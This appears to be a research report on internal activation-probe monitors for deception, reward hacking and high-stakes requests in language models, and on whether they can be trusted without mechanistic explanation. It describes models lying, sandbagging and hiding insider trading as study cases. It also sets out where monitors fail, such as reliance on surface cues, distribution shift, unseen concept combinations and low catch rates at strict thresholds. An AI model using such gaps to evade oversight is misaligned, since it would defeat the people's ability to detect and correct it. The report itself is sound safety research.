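# Trusting internal AI monitors that lack a mechanistic explanation

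## What an internal monitor is and what it would mean to explain one

An internal monitor checks an AI model while it runs by reading the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. It raises an alert when those numbers resemble the ones that accompanied an unwanted behavior in earlier examples. The behavior may be deception, help with a cyberattack, or reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task it has not really done. Other monitors read only text, such as the user's request or the model's answer. Reading the internal numbers takes very little extra computation because the model has to produce them anyway. Google DeepMind already runs monitors of this kind in its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

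Most internal monitors are simple classifiers with a few thousand fitted weights. Their builders can measure how often a classifier is right but usually cannot name what in the model's computation it responds to. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined two classifiers with this problem in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). One sorts true statements from false ones inside Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. Even when the researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively, the classifier ranked a random true statement above a random false one 98 percent of the time. They compared its weights with a dictionary of 16,384 directions that a separate network had extracted from the same layer of the model. Only 12 of the 100 directions that best matched the weights were also among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive.

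The other classifier, which Taufeeque and colleagues released in 2026, flags deceptive code, meaning programs that pass the visible tests because the answers are written into them. About three quarters of the classifier's score came from a part of the model's internal state that the dictionary did not contain, so even perfect labels on the dictionary's entries could not account for most of what the classifier reads.

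### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, two open models from Meta. Each layer adds to a running total for every token. Researchers call this total the residual stream, a term that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the field's core concepts. The list, or vector, for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h.

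An activation has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. By the middle layers it reflects much more than its own token, because the layers also carry information forward from earlier tokens. The activation on the last word of an answer can hold traces of an instruction from the start of the conversation. This mix of information makes activations worth reading, but it also makes it hard to know which information is being read.

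### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation as

s = w·h + b

that is, it multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. All the work lies in finding w and b. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B whose construction is easy to follow.

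They first created labeled texts by putting each of 306 true facts into two short conversations. The two are identical except for the opening line, which describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The user asks for a fact, and the assistant starts to give one but stops five words before the end of the sentence ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so it could still end in a truth or a lie.

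Next they ran the texts through the model and recorded activations, but only on the tokens of the unfinished fact. The opening line contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a classifier that saw it could pass the test by spotting that word. A surface cue is a word, format or topic that accompanies the target property in the data but isn't the property itself. Keeping such cues out takes effort. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, asked GPT-4o to write messages in which a bad answer could do serious harm, along with harmless ones, and found that the first batch relied heavily on certain words. They changed how they generated the messages, then dropped those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial".

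Bajwa and Poesio also used the training data to choose the layer. They tried all 32 and kept layer 12, the earliest of those that best separated honest from deceptive examples.

There are two common ways to fit w. The mean-difference direction needs no training at all: average the activations on the deceptive examples, average those on the honest ones, and subtract. Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that make the average of

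log(1 + exp(−y·s))

as small as possible over the training examples, where y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The penalty is close to zero when the score has the right sign and is large, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. The language model stays frozen throughout, as the training recipe in *Telling FIBS* (2026) specifies, and only the probe's parameters change. Neither method contains any notion of what deception is. Each will use whatever separates the two piles of examples.

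Each token in a text gets its own score, so the builder has to pool the scores into one. The best method depends on where the evidence is in the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods, including the average, the maximum, the score of the last token, and a weighted average with learned weights. Their last-token probe did poorly, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Last-token pooling worked best in Bajwa and Poesio's study of sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, where the example replies differed mainly in the final word. In very long inputs, averaging can hide one harmful passage among pages of ordinary text, so Kramár and colleagues switched to the maximum.

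In the last step, the monitor compares the pooled score to a threshold and raises an alert if the score exceeds it. The developer decides whether an alert leads to a refusal, a closer look by a larger model, or a human review.

### Error rates and AUROC

Once the threshold is set, two rates describe how the monitor performs on a test set. The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that trigger an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger one. Lowering the threshold raises both.

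AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is convenient for comparing probes, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe catches most positives at a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on records of Gemini models doing everyday office and shopping tasks, 37 of which contained a report to the user that the record itself contradicted. The probe read the activations of a smaller open model as it processed those records. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 7 of the 37 when the threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It caught 21 at 2 percent and all of them at 5 percent. These false-positive rates are per turn, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs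 with at least one false alarm would be higher. McKenzie and colleagues had the same difficulty. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes messages, compared with 55 percent for the best of the language-model monitors they tried, which use much more compute.

These scores also depend on the dataset. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on facts held out of training. On a different set of scenarios, where again only the opening instruction made an identical answer honest or deceptive, the best score was 0.992. On role-playing scenarios in which the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, the best score was only 0.706. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a monitor was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. This particular shift may affect probes on larger models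 less, since a similar probe on Llama-3.3-70B had scored 0.964 on the same role-playing data.

### Sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

To look inside a probe, researchers need to break activations into smaller, more meaningful pieces. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how it works. An encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths, one per dictionary entry. A sparsity rule keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then multiplies each remaining strength f by its direction d and adds the results to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training pushes ĥ toward h while keeping few entries active. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*,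 Tillman and Mossing (2025) used a dictionary of about 512,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 active at a time.

A dictionary direction is called a feature. Researchers, or more often language models, label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can also mean a single neuron, any direction in activation space, or a component of a circuit, so two papers about features may be about different objects.

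An SAE leaves something out. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to express, and some researchers call it dark matter, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) records. For a linear probe the consequence is simple arithmetic, because the score splits in the same way:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

For the deceptive-code probe, Tiwari and colleagues measured a margin of 3.84 on the full activation. The reconstruction contributed 1.00 of this and the error contributed 2.84. When they removed the features most aligned with the probe, about a third of its predictions flipped on the reconstructed activations, but almost none flipped on the real ones.

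An SAE gives only one possible description of the information it captures. It is trained without labels, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two properties always occur together in the data, no amount of training on reconstruction alone will reliably separate them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that the dictionary is not unique either, and concludes that features underdetermine the mechanism. A probe's task is easier because the probe is trained with labels and can combine every dimension at once. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a network for analyzing neutrino detections, a probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed validation on the same task.

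Steering tests influence by replacing h with h + αv while the model runs and checking whether its behavior changes. The vector v is often the probe's own direction. Bajwa and Poesio calibrated the strength α so that α = 1 moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. The result depends on which behavior is measured. In the role-playing scenarios, steering at α = 2 shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive by about a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, but the deceptiveness of the text it then wrote changed by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale at any strength they tried.

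Ablation removes part of an activation and lets the model continue its computation from what remains. An experimenter can ablate a set of features by subtracting their contributions, the products f·d, from the activation, or ablate a single direction by removing the component of h along it. If the model's output changes and the text is still well-formed, something downstream depended on the part that was removed.

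### Three meanings of "explained"

People who ask for an explanation of a monitor may want any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest kind of explanation is a set of labels for the parts of the readout. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, did this for the data behind a deception probe. They broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and had a language model describe what each one seems to encode, based on the eight examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. They call these claims descriptive, not causal, because they did not test the effect of removing any of the directions from the running model.

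A stricter requirement is evidence that the model uses what the monitor reads. Information can be present in an activation without affecting the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats whether the model uses it as the main question probing leaves open, and only an intervention such as steering or ablation can settle it. The truth probe in Gemma meets this requirement reasonably well. Tiwari and colleagues did not need feature labels to show this. When they ablated the probe's whole direction, 18 percent of the model's true-or-false answers flipped, while ablating 16 random features flipped under 1 percent.

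Features can also have convincing labels yet stay inactive when the labeled behavior occurs. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a hidden-role game that rewards lying about one's team, and examined SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal". Most of these features stayed inactive while the model lied. When the researchers turned features with deception-related labels all the way down in Llama-3.3-70B, the model kept making the same false claim about its role. Turning down a feature labeled for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the method could change the output. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and cannot say whether the labels were wrong or the dictionary had missed the relevant computation. Either way, a monitor built from those features would have missed most of the lies, despite having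 a convincing label on every part.

The fullest kind of explanation traces the whole path from input to behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts SAE features, which describe an activation in isolation, with circuits, which describe how components in different layers act on one another to produce an output. In a well-known example, researchers identified the components that work together to pick out the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. A similar account of deception would have to show which components respond to a reason to mislead, how their output reaches the layer the probe reads, and how later layers turn it into a false sentence.

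For monitors, a mechanistic explanation identifies which internal components carry a property and how they produce behavior, and is confirmed by intervention. Labeling the components is not enough, because the explanation must include evidence that the model uses the property.

### Two views of what earns trust

A developer wants assurance from a monitor, meaning a justified bound on how often the monitor fails and the conditions under which that bound holds. There are two views on what can justify such a bound.

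On the behavioral-readout view, trust in a monitor should depend on how well its predictions do in tests, whatever it reads. The monitor should raise an alert when the behavior occurs and not otherwise, and tests measure exactly that. If testers suspect that it relies on a surface cue, they can remove the cue and measure again. They can also collect cases from new situations if they worry about how it will perform there. An explanation that doesn't change the expected error rate adds no assurance, and explanations can be wrong in ways that only a test would reveal.

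On the mechanism-based view, we can trust a monitor when we know what information it reads from the model and how the model uses that information. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and the most dangerous failures may come from cases nobody could sample in advance, such as a new model, an unfamiliar task, or a new form of deception. A monitor may rely on a surface cue that accompanies deception in every available test but not in actual use. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict where the monitor will fail, which isn't possible from a record of past successes alone.

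## What theory says an accurate linear readout proves

A linear probe that scores well on held-out examples directly proves that the activation space contains a direction separating the positive and negative examples in that test. Under the behavioral-readout view, little more is needed, provided the test resembles the cases the monitor will meet. Under the mechanism-based view, the direction must also belong to something the model computes and uses, which accuracy alone doesn't establish. Several mathematical results show how much these two claims differ. By contrast, according to an argument from 2026, the design of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, forces them to store information linearly.

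### Random networks also support accurate probes

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, build on a classical result about networks that nobody has trained. Each output of a network with random weights is an arbitrary function of the input. Suppose the property of interest is a weighted average of all the functions such a network could have drawn. A probe on a network with d outputs can apply the same weights to the d functions it did draw. Its squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/d, for the same reason that a larger opinion poll is more accurate. In the formal version, a linear readout of k properties has a mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

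d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

Here K limits the size of each output and R measures how complicated the properties are as functions of the input. The proof does not involve learning.

The result depends heavily on R. A property with a simple relation to the input needs few random outputs, while a complicated one may need more than any real network has. The theorem gives no figure for deception or reward hacking. It shows that a probe can be accurate without any learned mechanism behind it, but not whether this is true of a particular probe. A practical check is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model and see how much accuracy remains.

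Kutluozen and colleagues contrast the random case with what they call a linear world model. In this report's notation, a network has a linear world model of a set of properties z if its activations have the form

h = W z̃ + μ + ε

where z̃ is z rescaled so that the properties are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant, and ε is everything else. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with the properties and small. Its average squared length can be at most σ² times the variance that the properties contribute, so a small σ² means that they account for most of what happens in the activation. This is a much stronger condition than being readable by a probe.

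To tell the cases apart, the researchers run the probe backward. The usual forward R² is the share of a property's variance that a linear readout of the activation can predict. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's variance that a linear function of the properties can predict. If h = Az + μ + ε, with ε again uncorrelated with z, it equals

reverse R² = tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) / [tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) + tr Cov(ε)]

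The reverse R² is the fraction of the activation's total variance that comes from the properties. Adding more unrelated activity to the activation lowers this fraction toward zero, but the forward R² can stay at 1.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they knew the ground truth. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 fixed cosine functions, and fed the result to a small network. A probe then tried to recover the two numbers. On networks with random weights, the forward R² was close to 1 once the networks were about 100 units wide, but the reverse R² leveled off near 0.2. They also trained networks of 1,024 units to report the two numbers. The reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.7841 without it. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases, so probe accuracy did not reveal the difference. The researchers' explanation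 is that reading a property from a faint direction takes large readout weights, and a penalty on those weights pushes the property into the dominant directions.

Real networks fell in between. The researchers drew cartoon scenes with people and animals at known positions and showed them to DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Probes for the positions reached a forward R² of 0.91 on the trained model and 0.66 on an untrained copy. The reverse R² was 0.19 on the trained model and 0.02 on the untrained copy. Training clearly added structure related to the positions, but the untrained copy already reached nearly three quarters of the trained model's forward R². Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) and a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257). A property can therefore be easier to read from a larger model even though it takes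 up less of the representation.

These results bear on monitors only indirectly. The networks were small simulations and vision models, and the researchers leave language models to future work. A low score on their tests rules out a linear world model, but a high score doesn't establish one. On images of a single colored shape, an untrained network had a reverse R² of 0.67, because shape and color account for most of the pixels anyway, while the trained network had 0.11.

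A low score would also be unsurprising for a safety property, even one that the model represents perfectly. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, and one of them records perfectly whether the model is being deceptive. The reverse R² for deception is then 1/4,096, or about 0.02 percent. Deception is one of thousands of properties a language model has to represent, so it would carry little variance under any mechanism. For monitors, the useful part of this work is the comparison with an untrained network.

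### Control tasks

An earlier worry was that a probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label words by part of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model of the time. For comparison, they built a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the same 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because these labels were random, a probe could only succeed by memorizing which word had which label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

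A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer made the probe no meaningfully better at grammar, but much better at memorizing random labels. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorized a lot. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorize.

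Control tasks have a weakness as a test of probes, because accuracy on them depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe, based on prompting the model, that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by that gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The study therefore gives reason to doubt that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

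Researchers still use control tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran them on probes that predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer. Control tasks can catch a probe that memorizes its labels, but not one that relies on a surface cue in the data. Suppose every deceptive example in a dataset contains the same phrase. A probe that detects the phrase will do well on the real labels and no better than chance on shuffled ones, so its selectivity will be high. For a monitor, then, high selectivity doesn't establish that the representation genuinely encodes the property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that it does.

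### Why good weights can look meaningless

Another way to find out what a probe reads is to look at its largest weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why this can mislead in their paper on brain recordings, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They compared a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function is located before cutting, with the builder of a communication device for paralyzed patients, who only needs to decode a patient's intention accurately. The weights of a classifier that decodes intentions well can be badly misleading about where a function is located.

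Their simplest example has two measurements, and the same arithmetic applies to two coordinates of an activation. Call the coordinates a and b, and let

a = s + n, b = n

where s is the property of interest, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and n is unrelated noise with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. The sign of a matches s about 69 percent of the time, because the noise is often large enough to flip it. Coordinate b contains only noise and is useless by itself. But a − b equals s exactly, so a probe with weights (1, −1) is always right.

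This perfect probe uses b to cancel the noise in a, so it gives b as much weight as a even though b carries no information about s. Anyone who used the size of the weights to locate the property would wrongly conclude that half of it is in b. The mean-difference direction gives the correct location. The average of (a, b) is (1, 0) when s = +1 and (−1, 0) when s = −1, so the difference is (2, 0), which points along a alone. The best probe direction is 45 degrees away from the mean-difference direction.

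The weight vector is a filter, which describes how to extract the property. Haufe and colleagues call its counterpart the activation pattern, which describes where the property shows up. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the coordinates vary together, gives the pattern. In the example, that matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which removes the misleading weight on b.

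For two classes in any number of dimensions, the filter is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations on positive and negative examples and Σ is the covariance within each class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this formula, known as Fisher's discriminant, to language models. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. Logistic regression approaches the same direction for such classes when data are plentiful, but not always when there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common with language models.

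The example shows what Σ⁻¹ does. Within each class, all the variation is along (1, 1), because n moves a and b together, and its variance in that direction is 8. There is none along (1, −1). Strictly, Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker have the same difficulty when they estimate thousands of dimensions from fewer examples, and they solve it by adding a small constant λ to the variance in every direction. Splitting the mean difference (2, 0) into (1, 1) + (1, −1) and dividing each part by its adjusted variance gives

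w = (1, 1)/(8 + λ) + (1, −1)/λ

When λ is small, the second term dominates and w points along (1, −1), the perfect probe. When λ is very large, the noise no longer affects w, which points along (2, 0), the mean difference. If each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 1, the same formula with λ = 1 gives weights in the ratio 5 to −4. The resulting probe is right about 77 percent of the time, against 67 percent for a alone.

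The filter and the pattern point the same way only if the activations vary equally in all directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the difference as one between where a concept can be detected and where it is. In language models, the two directions are far apart. For the 150 probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas examined, the pattern was almost identical to the mean difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity between the filter weights and the pattern was only 0.2 to 0.3, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. The direction that detects a property best may also be a poor one for changing it, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment in three models.

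Odd-looking components in a probe's weights are weak evidence against the probe. A good deception monitor may put large weights on topic, length or writing style because it has to subtract their effects. Making the weights sparse doesn't ensure that they show where the signal is, because a filter with few nonzero weights can extract a signal spread over many channels, as Haufe and colleagues note. In their simulation with 64 channels, the weights of three classifiers correlated with the signal's true location at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns computed from those weights correlated at 0.96 or higher.

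However, the probe a − b works only while b contains the same noise as a. Suppose that in deployment b still looks the same on its own, but its noise has become independent of the noise in a. Subtracting b then adds noise instead of removing it, and the probe's accuracy drops from 100 percent to about 64 percent, below the 69 percent accuracy of using a alone. A test on data with this change would reveal the drop, and someone who knew that the probe subtracts b would have a reason to collect such data before the change happened.

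The pattern is not a mechanistic explanation either, because it picks up everything that varies with the label. If the deceptive examples are also longer than the honest ones, the pattern will include length. Haufe and colleagues likewise note that neither kind of model can separate brain processes that are active together.

### The argument that architecture forces linear structure

The results so far don't explain why linear probes work so often. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that it follows from how transformers are built. Much of the communication inside a transformer goes through linear maps. An attention head moves information from one token to another by multiplying activations by a fixed matrix. The final step, the unembedding, multiplies the last activation by another matrix to get a score for every possible next token. They reason that if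 later parts of the model can only read a property through such a matrix, earlier parts have to write it in a form that the matrix can read.

Their theorem concerns "communicable" properties, which occur in more than one context and whose value is given by the same weighted sum of the matrix's outputs in every context. That sum is a linear function of the activation h, written w·h for some fixed w. If two contexts share the same value of the property, w·h is the same for both, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation space that determines the value therefore depends on w, not on the context. For example, "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would have to share a direction.

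The proof is sound, but its result follows mostly from the definition, which assumes that a linear readout exists and is exact in every context. A monitor's builder would like to know whether that assumption holds. The requirement that the readout go through the unembedding excludes little, because a vocabulary has many times more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so a suitable weighting of the token scores can normally reproduce any w. A probe that detects a surface cue would meet the definition as easily as one that detects deception, as long as the cue never failed. The theorem also doesn't show that a fitted probe's w is the one the model's own layers use.

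Experiments give some support to the claim that a linear reader forces a model to store information linearly, at least for the answer the model is about to give. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear unembedding with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in those runs too. A nonlinear reader thus lets a model store its answer in a form that a linear probe can't read.

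Directions taken from single words can also classify descriptions that avoid those words. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 83 percent for five countries and 52 percent for six emotions, where chance is 20 and 17 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best attention head on each task. They still suggest that ordinary concepts have directions that are fairly stable across wordings, though less so for emotions than for countries.

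It is an open question whether the architectural argument applies to deception as it does to countries. A model has to put a country's name into words, so the unembedding needs to read it, but a model seldom needs to say that it is deceiving someone. An intention to deceive could instead affect the output through nonlinear steps, such as the calculation of which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. Saurez and colleagues say their result may not hold for properties that work through that kind of routing. The architectural argument makes the success of linear probes less surprising but doesn't guarantee it for a particular safety property.

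### New combinations of familiar concepts

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that a linear probe can fail even if models store concepts along linear directions. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. This is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so a probe for one concept picks up traces of others. The researchers estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical activation has about 4,096. These estimates leave out unknown constants in the formulas and apply to recovering all the concepts, so they don't rule out an accurate probe for one of them.

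The paper's smallest example has three concepts represented in two dimensions, with two active at a time at strengths between 0 and 1. The probe must detect whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.5. The training data includes concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, only one linear rule sorts the training cases perfectly. Its score equals concept 1's strength when concepts 1 and 2 are active, and the negative of concept 3's strength when 2 and 3 are active. The threshold is 0.5. When 1 and 3 are active together, the score is concept 1's strength minus concept 3's. If those strengths are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is only 0.3, so the probe misses concept 1. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe catches only a quarter of the positive cases in this new combination. A nonlinear method can still recover both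 strengths exactly by identifying which two directions the activation lies between.

For a monitor, concept 1 might be deception and concept 3 a kind of task that never occurred with deception in the training data. Each concept would still appear in the training data, and an ordinary held-out test would not reveal a problem because it would contain only the same combinations.

The failure was milder in larger simulations. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were about 83 percent accurate on new combinations of concepts. A method that learned the concept directions and then searched for the best combination for each input reached 92 percent, and the same search with the true directions reached about 97 percent. With many more concepts, the learned directions became unreliable and the linear probe did better than the method that used them. On text classification with Gemma-2-2B activations,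 where the training and test data had the same mix of concepts, the method with learned directions led the linear probe by only 0.2 percentage points. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not test new combinations on language models because no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts.

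## Tests on new data and with telltale words removed

The easiest test of a monitor scores the probe on labeled examples held out of training. Most probes do well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate probe to each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the held-out fifth of the data. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This is weak evidence about deployment, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and share its quirks. A harder test uses examples from another source, and an even harder one changes the wording so that the usual words no longer reveal the answer.

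### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had one of the best-known successes on new sources. Much as Bajwa and Poesio later did, they built a probe from plain facts that a model starts to state after being told to be honest or deceptive. They then tested it on responses in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, puts their AUROCs at 0.96 to 0.999 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The facts share little vocabulary with stock trades, so a memorized word list could hardly produce such scores. But the probe also fired on some completely honest responses.

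The same method did much worse on a smaller model. Natarajan and colleagues used the same pair of instructions with Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to convince the user of something false, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on questions where the prompt pressures the model to contradict a fact it knows. Size may explain why the probe did better on the larger model, but the test responses also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this. Yoo and Skapars found a similar spread with Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-playing, scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other deception datasets.

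Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 versions of such a probe with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens to find out which choices matter. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The small effect of the facts makes it unlikely that the probes depend on subject matter, but it is weaker evidence that they detect intent, because the training labels only record which instruction the model received. A probe could also separate the two groups by detecting role-playing or traces of the instruction itself.

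Some of the default probe's errors suggest that it responds at least partly to something other than deception. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one scenario, the model speaks for Boeing and is told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe scored the model's truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions about outright lies classified it correctly. However, probes built from instructions about harmless behavior, such as joking, gave scores that clustered apart from those of the deception probes, so the deception probes respond to more than the presence of an unusual instruction.

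On every dataset, at least one of 16 probes, each built around one kind of deception such as bluffing or concealment, beat the default. Choosing the best probe for each dataset would raise the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but that choice requires labeled results from that dataset. When the researchers used a small validation set to choose one probe for all ten datasets, the mean was only 0.721. They also wrote a new test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of the 16, so knowing the kind of deception in advance helps. A developer who doesn't know what kind to expect should expect a mean closer to 0.721 than to 0.797.

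### Transfer from invented to real conversations

Results are better for probes that detect a property of the whole situation. McKenzie and colleagues trained such probes on high- and low-stakes messages written by GPT-4o, using activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested them on six other datasets, five of which contain text from people, including medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

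These test sets leave out difficult conversations with middling stakes. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped those it rated between 4 and 7 or was unsure about. GPT-4o also labeled the training data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. This is less serious than the missing conversations, because the researchers checked a subset by hand and found substantial agreement.

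The probe's main advantage was that it needed about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy, provided that the monitored model was running anyway. The largest language models had a higher AUROC than the probe when the researchers simply asked them to judge the conversation. A combined system, in which the probe scores everything and passes uncertain cases to a language model, often matched the language model alone with a half to a third of the computation. Adding 32 labeled examples from the target source improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted monitor.

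A monitor can score well on new data and still depend on particular words. McKenzie and colleagues wrote some difficult prompts by hand, including one from a person who had used emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified this prompt as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". Ethical language had the opposite effect, so the probe could miss a request about "responsible money laundering". It can make such errors and still have a mean AUROC above 0.91 because few conversations in the test sets use words that suggest different stakes from the actual situation.

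### How much variety the training data needs

How well a probe works on new data depends heavily on whether its training data covers the kinds of cases it will be used on. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 invented conversations to detect three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The study used 14 test sets, with Gemma-3-27B as the main model. Cutting the training data from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the AUROC by less than 0.03 for high stakes and at most about 0.06 for harm, but by up to 0.21 for instruction-following.

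Probes for instruction-following needed more training data mainly because they transferred poorly between kinds of case, which accounted for 79 percent of the gap in data needs on invented conversations and 66 percent on real ones. Checkervarty measured this by training on one kind of case at a time, such as needless refusals or answers that ignore a newly supplied document. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction-following. On real conversations the figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Within a single kind, half of the possible improvement took about 11 examples for instruction-following and 7 for the other two properties, which suggests that instruction-following is only slightly harder to read from activations.

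A developer can run this check before deployment with only a training set sorted by kind, holding out each kind in turn and testing the probe on it. Weak transfer suggests the probe may miss a kind that nobody thought to include. If transfer is strong, that is reassuring only if the unforeseen kind resembles the known ones about as much as they resemble each other, and three properties are too few to establish a general rule.

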